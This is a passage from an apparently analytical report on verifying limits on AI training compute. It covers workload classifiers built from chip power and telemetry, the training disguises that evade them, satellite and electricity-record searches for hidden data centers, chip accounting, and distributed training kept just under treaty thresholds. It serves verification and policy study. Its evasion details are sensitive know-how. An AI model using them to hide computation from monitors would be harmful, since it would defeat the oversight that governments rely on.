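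Inspectors could check inference (the use of a finished model, for example to answer customers) in a similar way. They would re-run a sample of the declared work to confirm that the declared model produces the declared output from the declared input. However, re-runs test only work that the owner has declared, so even a very large sample would miss computation that appears in no log.

To close that gap, inspectors need an upper limit on everything the chips could have computed. Every operation uses energy, but a power reading alone barely limits hidden work, because the energy per operation varies a good deal with the number format and the data. One reading therefore fits many different amounts of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of this range on Nvidia A100 chips. The largest hidden computation that a power reading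 could not rule out was at least 0.41 and at most 1.16 times the machine's maximum in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips handle some formats faster than others.

With re-runs of the declared work and every other restriction considered, the bound on computation that inspectors could not exclude fell to 0.059 of peak output. If the same share held for 10,000 H100s, inspectors could not exclude computation equal to the peak output of 590 chips. Those chips would take 20 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 54 years to perform 10²⁷, so the method could support a loose cap but not the strictest one.

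### Why one slip is enough

Shavit describes the violator as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will cheat only if they can still appear honest. This is presumably true of most companies and many governments. A single failed check is enough to expose such a violator.

Mediocre checks are valuable in combination if they are independent. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a run, the run escapes three checks with probability 0.5³, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time. Five checks catch it 97% of the time. An inspectorate can therefore use several cheap random checks instead of one expensive check that almost never fails. A violator also has to prepare every chip for inspection, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the inspectors will draw.

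The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Two checks that use the same meter will both fail if somebody tampers with it. Inspectors can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of evidence, such as fingerprints, power readings and staff interviews, but they can't prove that the checks share no weakness.

Several owners might also pool their chips, so that the forbidden work is a small share of what each one does. Shavit considers this a serious problem between states, because a government could order its companies to take part. Inspectors would have to treat all the chips in a country, or in the world, as one stock and draw many more samples. In the table above, detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes 771 inspections a year in a stock of 100,000 chips and 77,200 in a stock of 10 million. The number of inspections is still manageable for the largest runs.

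Inspectors also have to be able to recognise a slip. A fingerprint that belongs to a forbidden run is close to proof, but an odd power reading is not. The sampling formula applies to false alarms too. If each check has a 1% chance of raising one, 299 checks of a compliant owner have a 95% chance of raising at least one. If inspectors counted every alarm as a slip, they would find nearly every compliant owner guilty. They can therefore use a simple check only to decide where to look next, and need a more intensive one, such as a re-run, to determine whether a violation occurred.

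The sample may also leave out some chips. AI chips run climate models and other scientific work too, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt from the fingerprints, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Fewer chips would need the exemption if there were a good workload classifier, a program that uses physical measurements to infer what a chip is doing.

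### What classifiers can recognise

Training is physically different from inference. Both pass data forward through the model, but training then works backward through it to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. The chip's power draw also follows a repeating pattern as training cycles through these steps.

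Three studies from 2026 tested how well a program can recognise this. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, which do not reveal the model or its data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cable so they did not have to rely on the chip's own readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but to test whether the chip was doing the work its owner had declared.

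| | Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | Kimpson (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | nine built-in readings, once a second | supply current, 10 million times a second | supply current, 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | nine Nvidia models, at most 8 chips together | one H200 | one H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
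| AI models | many, up to 70 billion weights in training | 17, with 4 to 21 billion weights | one, with 168 million weights |
| Main result | 98.2% of classifications correct | 97% correct on models new to the classifier | all 188 hidden training episodes found |

The first two studies used a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that learn from labelled examples and then vote on each recording. In the June study, the classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It was also at least 99% accurate on each type of chip it had not learned from, as long as its examples came from a variety of other chips.

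All three studies also included training that the researchers had deliberately disguised. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds, designing disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. Their original classifier, which had learned only from undisguised work, missed one kind entirely and most of several others. After retraining, it caught every kind that it had seen. The more useful number is how it did on disguises left out of its examples, since a real violator would presumably use a new one. There it caught 95.2% on average, or 92.2% once they included attacks by somebody who knew the classifier's inner workings. The average for the worst kind was 43%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the June result for unseen disguises, but that is the accuracy over all runs together.)

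Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on four kinds of disguise, each time leaving the tested kind out of the training examples. It caught at least 99% of three kinds and 48–88% of the fourth. An additional rule raised the fourth to 98% or more, but they wrote it after seeing what the classifier had missed, so the improvement is weak evidence that the rule would help against a new disguise. The lowest detection rates in the June and September studies come from closely related disguises, so the two classifiers' misses are not independent, and multiplying their miss rates would overstate how well they work together.

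In the September study, the four kinds of disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that would normally take 30 days would take 42 to 98 days. The longer run gives inspectors more opportunities to look.

A violator who controls the machine could also try to defeat the June method by falsifying the built-in readings instead of disguising the training run. Rahman and Tajdari state that their result holds only if the chip protects the readings from tampering, and Kimpson and colleagues note that such protection does not yet exist. External probes avoid this problem, but someone has to install and guard one at every chip. Combining the two kinds of measurement may work better than using either alone. When Rahman and Tajdari put an ordinary plug-in power meter on a desktop computer, it registered activity during some disguised runs that did not show up in the chip's own readings.

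### Checking work against its declaration

Kimpson's program learned only from recordings of a chip doing permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything that looked different. This approach doesn't require guessing what a violator might try. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. During a separate day of testing, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, the shortest of which lasted five seconds. In 47 of these episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

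Kimpson then tested the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One had been hardened against evasion by including disguised training in the examples it learned from. It caught all three hidden runs in the comparison, but it also flagged 100% of the declared prefill as training. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt before answering, and it uses a chip heavily, as training does. The other classifier flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

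The test used a single recording of prefill, about 14 minutes long, from a much smaller model and with different measuring equipment, so it does not prove that hardening always has this effect. It does show that a classifier with excellent results in one laboratory can fail on ordinary work in another. Every chatbot does prefill when it reads a prompt, and some data centers set aside whole groups of servers for it. This classifier would flag those servers whenever they were busy.

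Kimpson's own method fails in a different way, when its recordings leave out something the chip is allowed to do. With idling left out, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. The result was worse when the program had learned only from text generation and idling appeared only in the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and because it raised no false alarms either, it seemed to be working perfectly. Forbidden training during the recordings can also stop the monitor from detecting such training, so inspectors must supervise the recordings. They should also record on several days, because in a rougher test a monitor that used recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days.

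An alarm from this method means only that the work was undeclared. The program signaled an alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, such as plain matrix multiplication, and it also flagged a training run that discarded all its results. An owner who changes software and forgets to report it would trigger the same alarm as a violator.

### Where to set the alarm

A classifier usually produces a score, which counts as an alarm if it passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent work. The June classifier missed about 8% of disguised runs and flagged 3.06% of innocent work at one threshold, and a different threshold would change both rates.

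The trade-off can be steep. In the plutonium example, inspectors with a 5% false alarm probability had a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3σ. If they want fewer false alarms from the same measurement, they detect the same loss less often:

| False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 33% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which doesn't want to bother its customers. If a classifier gives a result every 30 seconds and 3.06% of results are false alarms, each chip produces about 88 false alarms a day.

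Inspectors can partly avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections by combining several results. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when at least three of five successive windows exceed the threshold. Suppose each window independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run. Requiring three out of five lowers the false alarm probability to 0.12% and raises the detection probability to 94%. The real gain is smaller because Kimpson's windows overlap and successive readings are similar.

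In Kimpson's own test, the monitor found all 188 episodes whether the threshold allowed 1% or 10% of windows from permitted work to exceed it. But permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71, so the two ranges overlapped slightly. More varied work on the chip could easily increase the overlap, and the choice of threshold would then matter a great deal.

### From a few chips to a whole data center

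None of these experiments used more than eight chips, and two used only one. A large cluster could be easier to monitor in some respects, because chips that train together constantly exchange results, which leaves additional traces. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when the disguise was new to the classifier. However, this result covers only four kinds of disguise, and each training run was confined to a single machine.

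Power draw can also reveal training in a full data center. The chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and that would need only two meter readings a second. With false alarms at 1%, the program recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. But all of the data was simulated, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham had not checked their model of inference power against any real measurements. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

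The simulation also shows that repeated checks can catch fewer runs than their average detection rate suggests. Against the most effective disguise, the program detected training in 27% of five-minute periods. If detection were independent across the 288 periods in a day, practically no run would escape for the whole day, but 13% did, at a false alarm probability of 0.1% per run. The 27% was an average over runs that the program detected easily and runs that it hardly ever detected, and for 25 of the 200 simulated runs, watching for longer would not have helped. Random sampling reduces the risk that inspectors happen to look in the wrong places, but it doesn't help if a disguise works everywhere.

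That disguise did not slow the chips down, but it made the training less effective. In an experiment by Kimpson and colleagues on a model with 30 million weights, the violator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another disguise required 267% more, and the program detected every run that used it within six hours. Nobody knows whether the increases in compute would be similar for a frontier model.

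The laboratory experiments provide the least evidence on false alarms. Kimpson reports one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran declared inference for only 28 minutes. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. The studies also left out much of what a busy data center does, such as serving thousands of users at once. All three experiments used Nvidia chips, while a data center may use chips from Google, AMD or Huawei. The researchers devised the disguises themselves, with limited time and no state backing, and only trials with planted violations in working data centers could show how much difference that makes.

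Even a perfect classifier could show only that a chip is training, not whether the run will stop at 10²³ FLOP or continue to 10²⁵. If an agreement allows training below a cap, the alarm may therefore go off during a legal run. To determine whether a run will exceed the cap, inspectors also need the number of chips, the duration and a training record they can test using Shavit's fingerprints. If the agreement bans all training in a particular facility, the classifier's result would be enough to send in an inspector.

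## Finding undeclared clusters and missing chips

If a developer trains on a cluster it never reported, inspectors can't use fingerprints, power probes or re-runs until somebody finds the building. The chance of finding it depends mainly on its size.

In the formula D(s, T), s was the size of the violation in FLOP. For finding a hidden site, the number of chips matters more, because it determines how much power the site draws and how much heat it gives off. A violator can use fewer chips by running them for longer. At 40% of peak speed, the run of 10²⁴ FLOP that takes 10,000 H100s three days would take 100 H100s nine and a half months. Inspectors would have a hundred times as long to find the smaller cluster, but it would be much harder to spot.

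Inspectors can look for the buildings, or they can add up the chips that factories have made and ask where the missing ones went.

### From a campus to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten consider what would distinguish a site with 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents from an ordinary building. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 MW and is hard to mistake for anything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says analysts look for large halls with pale, flat roofs, a substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of big cooling fans in commercial images with a resolution of 50 cm or better. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These are guidelines, since substations in hot countries may be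 indoors and some sites get their power from a plant elsewhere. Analysts can also compare images taken months apart to watch the site being built.

Satellites can also detect the heat from a large computing site. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which the cooling systems and transformers of a very large bitcoin mine stand out. The image shows that machines are running, but heat alone doesn't distinguish bitcoin mining from AI training, since both produce it.

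A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. It still needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building therefore stands out.

A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs no cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building that are also used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, with cooling units much like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. In SatVu's thermal image, such a container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

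| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else draws as much power | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | large fan arrays and chillers | the largest data centers, crypto mines and factories | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | at least several hundred data centers, plus smelters and paper mills | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | thousands of data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores | 1 month |
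| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | tens of thousands of data centers, plus millions of businesses | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Larger sites are fairly clearly easier to detect, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no percentages, so the probability of detecting a site of any given size is unknown.

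For the loosest proposed cap, the shape of the curve may be enough. Exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which would draw 80 MW. Exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 80, which wouldn't fill the container. The clusters a cap has to catch also get smaller over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that needs a 10,000-chip site today will need a 1,000-chip site in about two years and a container in about four.

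### What Clymer's classifier found

The 10 MW line rests largely on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

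A perfect score means little without the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. If a program finds all n sites in a test, the 95% lower confidence bound on its true detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). That is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. The four misses are also weak evidence. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the true rate below 10 MW could be anywhere from zero to about 53%. The argument about cooling equipment is a better reason than these four cases to expect failure at small sizes.

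They also don't say how many ordinary buildings the program flagged by mistake. In a search of a whole country, this number matters as much as the detection rate. If the program flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 candidates to check. Any such test can also only include data centers somebody has already found, which are presumably easier to recognise than hidden ones.

### Recognising a site and discovering it

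Discovering a data center is harder than recognising one in a picture, which is what Clymer's program had to do. The best public evidence on discovery comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide.

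The 15% figure can't be read as a detection rate, because Epoch was only looking for the largest sites and was still expanding its search. But Epoch's method shows that open research depends on leads. Usually a news story, a rumour or an existing database points Epoch to a site, and images then confirm the details. Epoch expects some data centers to be too obscure to produce such a lead, and it warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Its concern about missing sites therefore starts at ten times the size at which Clymer's program started to miss them.

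Images are also a poor guide to how many chips a site holds. Epoch estimates power from the number and size of the cooling fans, and the actual cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate. A site that appears to hold 10,000 H100-equivalents might therefore hold 5,000 or 20,000. The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation agrees that images cannot show the chips, but finds them useful for checking what companies claim about construction.

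Money would also limit a blind search. According to the Federation's report, commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single pass would cost at least $144 million. A great power could afford that, but hardly every week, and it would still need people or programs to examine the images. It makes more sense to begin with places that have a large supply of electricity.

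### Electricity and other traces

AI chips in constant use draw roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider utility records a second way to find hidden sites. A 10 MW load is visible in these records, but so are many other facilities with similar loads. They cite a 2023 survey that estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, a range its authors thought was probably too low. The United States alone has at least 137 crypto mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, and smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock. At 100 kW, the records are nearly useless because millions of American businesses look the same.

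An owner can also generate power on site, and the utility will have no record of it. The method also relies on the utility's cooperation. If the government is the violator, inspectors have little reason to trust the records they get.

Other technical methods have narrower uses. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state has to let them in. Intercepting communications reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration and noise from compressors and fans, even from an underground site. But somebody has to place them nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion about a particular building but are no use for searching a whole country.

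### Counting chips instead of buildings

A hidden cluster leaves a gap in the books if somebody knows how many chips there should be:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips located

For new chips, an inspectorate could make this count nearly exact by following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work at any threshold in principle, because every chip has its own record. In practice, it gets harder as the cap gets stricter, because eighty chips fill only ten eight-chip servers, which are easier to lose in transit than ten thousand. If tracking failed altogether, governments could stop production at the few factories involved. Secret factories are unrealistic at present because they would be larger and more complex than the data centers they supplied.

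The chips that already exist are the bigger problem, because nobody registered them as they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

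The bound is very loose. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. A single site with a million H100s would draw a gigawatt and could hardly stay hidden, but a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each might escape detection.

It also assumes that the hidden chips are among those without a known owner. A company known to own 500,000 chips could keep 50,000 of them at an address that appears in no public document, and they would still count as traced because their owner is known. If its government wanted a secret cluster, using chips like these might be the easiest way to get one.

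The total is also uncertain, because outside researchers had to estimate it. Suppose the estimate of 20.2 million chips has a standard deviation of 1%, or about 200,000 chips. By the rule from plutonium accounting, the smallest shortfall that chip accounting would detect with 95% probability is 3.3 times that, or roughly 670,000 chips. An official count from factory records would make much smaller shortfalls detectable, provided the records are complete.

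Sales records are also reliable only if buyers are honest. American export rules already require sellers to trace AI chips to their end users, yet chips still reach Chinese institutions through middlemen. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes several of these institutions, including a university that has supplied a ship design institute owned by China's state shipbuilder and Minzu University, which awarded a contract for a facial recognition server. C4ADS blames enforcement gaps at resellers and distributors, and wants stricter checks on them.

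Cases like these prove that the smuggling routes exist, but not how many chips have taken them, because undetected smuggling isn't counted. They also cast some doubt on the 78% figure. If 2% of the traced chips had changed hands without being detected, more than 300,000 would be listed under the wrong owner. Exporters today, though, have customers who want the chips, and no register follows each chip after the sale. Leakage under export controls may therefore be a poor guide to leakage under an agreement that both governments want to work.

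### How much a government could hide

The most specific estimate of how much AI compute a state could secretly obtain comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. In a supplement, the group works out how a secret Chinese project might get its chips. A reader's comment on the group's follow-up post, *Plan A*, quotes the result: a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

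This range is an 80% confidence interval for the amount of hidden compute, not a detection probability. If the interval is symmetrical, there is a 10% chance that China could hide more than 1.4%. The range is also conditional on the United States carrying out its side of the plan competently. Detection here requires "unambiguous evidence", so American intelligence might well strongly suspect a project that counts as undetected.

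The same shares of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would be between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range becomes 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a project of that size could not go unnoticed at a single site, but it would have plenty of chips for many smaller sites.

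The estimate relies on reasoning similar to the bookkeeping above. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide. Governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The post says this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and the missing 1.5% is close to the upper end of the supplement's range. Public research has found the owners of 78% and the sites of perhaps 15%. Governments should get much further because, unlike Epoch, they could compel companies to open their books, but the 98.5% figure is a guess that nobody has tested.

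The estimate covers only what China could divert at the start. According to a reply in the same discussion, the median of 1.5 million does not yet account for detection, so some of these projects would presumably be discovered later. In the scenario, both governments are confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, largely because of lie detectors and AI systems that audit data without revealing it. The AI Futures Project lists both among the technologies it would like others to speed up. It also says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is therefore best read as the careful judgment of a few people.

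### Many small sites

Someone who has diverted 100,000 chips could split them across many sites. This makes each site harder to find, but it also gives inspectors more sites to find, and finding one may expose the others.

Suppose that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding one large site. If the owner divides it into ten, and inspectors find each with an independent probability q, all ten escape detection with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. Splitting lowers the risk that inspectors find at least one site only if q is below 1 − 0.1^(1/10), or about 21%. With a hundred sites, q has to be below about 2.3%. Splitting therefore helps a violator only if the probability of detection falls steeply enough as sites get smaller. If it drops sharply somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW, dividing a 10 MW site into ten may well lower the owner's risk.

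Until recently, the main obstacle to training a model across several buildings was that chips had to exchange results constantly, and connections between buildings are far slower than those inside a data center. Distributed training reduces this traffic by having each small group of chips, or node, work on its own part of the data and combine its results with those of other nodes over the internet.

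*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) describes a weakness in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s applies to each group of chips. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. Distributed training was therefore already forbidden, but a violator could collect thousands of chips in nodes just below the threshold. If inspectors found one node, its owner could claim that it was unrelated to any other.

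A researcher at MIRI built a simulator to see how well this would work. It extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. Based on the results, MIRI added a second limit, under which a group of chips also has to be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Newer chips often have more memory for the same speed. An H200, for example, computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so an unregistered node could contain nine of them instead of sixteen. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes.

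Such a network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to set up and maintain every one. MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that the operation could stay secret, but gives no probability. That probability depends on how likely outsiders are to discover each node. By a rough calculation, if each of 20,000 nodes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery during the run, the chance that outsiders discover at least one is practically 100%. It is 86% if each node's chance is 1 in 10,000, and 18% if it is 1 in 100,000. Chances of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 seem plausible enough for sites that strangers have to visit. Discovering one node would not prove that the others exist. MIRI says only that an inspection may turn up evidence linking it to the network, and that a violator can make this harder.

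The argument is much weaker near the treaty's cap. Eighty H200s, enough to exceed the cap within a year, would make up only nine nodes (a few more in practice, since distributed training wastes some computation). If each node has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, the probability of discovering any of them is about 1%. The memory limit makes a secret frontier model expensive and conspicuous, but does little to stop someone who wants to go slightly over the cap.

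### What several methods add up to

No single method finds every hidden site, so a monitoring body would use several. Three methods that each find 50% of sites together find 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if they fail independently.

They often won't. Suppose that 20% of sites are hidden in such a way that all three methods miss them. Each method still finds 50% of all sites, so it must find 62.5% of the other 80% (0.5 / 0.8). All three then miss one of these other sites with probability 0.375³, or about 5%, and together they find

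0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 76%

In general, if n methods each find a share p of all sites, and a share b is invisible to every one of them, the combined detection probability is

D = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − b))ⁿ]

This assumes that the methods are independent for the sites that are not invisible. D can't exceed 1 − b, however many methods are used.

| Share of sites invisible to all methods | One method | Three methods | Six methods |
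|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 87.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If all the methods share a 20% blind spot, going from three methods to six raises the detection probability by only four percentage points. Adding one method that works inside the blind spot would help more than adding three that share it.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks normal may still draw a suspicious amount of power. That's reasonable for two buildings of the same size, but not across different sizes, because both methods depend on how much power a site uses and fail when it uses little. In the extreme case, each method finds every site above 10 MW and none below it. If half of all hidden sites are below 10 MW, each method detects 50% of hidden sites, and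 using both still detects only 50%, as in the last row of the table. A monitoring body can avoid some of this error by estimating the combined probability separately for each size, instead of multiplying averages.

Politics can create a blind spot too, because one decision by a state can disable several detection methods at once. A state that refuses overflights may also falsify its electricity records and turn inspectors away, which outsiders could mistake for three separate failures.

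### People who know

Of all the detection methods, human sources are the least affected by the size of a site. An engineer, a customs officer or an accountant can report a container-sized site as easily as a large campus, and can also say what it is used for, which satellite images can't show. MIRI's draft treaty offers rewards and protection to people who report secret projects.

Size still matters somewhat, since a smaller site needs fewer staff. If each person who knows about the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, five people give a 5% chance of a report, fifty give 39% and five hundred give 99%. However, these chances are rarely independent in a secret project, because the state selects staff for loyalty and can threaten all of them at once. The formula for shared blind spots therefore applies here too. For a site with a hundred chips and a handful of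 trusted staff, human sources may be little more likely than satellites to detect it.

Advances in AI could make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and flood the world with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human agents will matter more. But it warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would make agents harder to recruit and meet.

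Nobody has published a figure for how often human sources reveal a secret site of a given kind. Koopmanschap and Barten think the smallest hidden cluster a state could expect to find depends on what intelligence agencies achieve with all their methods combined, which they consider hard to estimate from public information. The nuclear record helps little because it contains few cases and leaves out the secret sites that nobody discovered.

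## Detection latency and the time needed to train a model

Detecting a forbidden training run protects a training limit only if the detection comes before the model is finished. The monitoring body may have years or less than an hour to do this, depending on how many chips the violator has.

### The parts of latency

The detection latency L is the sum of four waits, counted from the first act of the violation:

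L = collecting + recognising + confirming + deciding

The collection stage lasts until the violation leaves a trace in something the monitoring body records or receives, such as a meter reading, a customs form or a letter from an engineer. The recognition stage lasts until a person or a program identifies that trace as suspicious. Someone then has to confirm the suspicion by ruling out innocent explanations, and the body has to decide that a violation has occurred.

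Inside a declared cluster, the first two waits can be short because the meters run continuously. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center and used an anytime-valid test, which lets monitors check the evidence as often as they like without pushing the overall false alarm probability above a fixed limit. The test detected most disguised runs within a day, but an alarm still has to go through the other two steps. If the alarm comes after one day, a re-run of the declared work takes three days and a panel needs a week to reach a finding, the total latency L is eleven days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the third day.

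Collecting evidence may well be the slowest step in detecting an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues list signals that could reveal one, including data center suppliers' records, news reports, social media posts and whistleblower reports. These signals appear at different stages of a project. A supplier may receive an order for specialised components before there is anything for a satellite to photograph, while a suspicious electricity load appears only once the chips are running.

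Chip smuggling gives an idea of how long the whole process can take. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that middlemen had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS published its findings at least eight months after each shipment, and more than three years after the earliest ones. Governments may have known sooner, so these lags are upper bounds on the time they took to detect those shipments.

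Governments then need the response time R to stop the project. As with nuclear material, detection is in time only if it leaves room for this within the violation time V:

L + R ≤ V

A body's promise of "detection within 30 days" is useful for assessing a limit only when someone compares those 30 days with V − R.

### How long the chips have to run

The training time is the total amount of computation divided by the rate at which the cluster performs it:

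training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At the 40% assumed so far, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so a thousand of them take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
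| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The diagonals repeat because only the ratio of FLOP to chips matters. Whenever a run needs 10²¹ FLOP per chip, it takes 29 days.

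The speed used in the table is an assumption, and a violator might train faster. H100s perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs. Under that assumption, each H100 would perform 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, which would cut a 29-day run to 12 days. A violator who disguises the run or spreads it over many small sites will take longer than the table shows, but a monitoring body should plan for the fast case.

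### What a periodic inspection can miss

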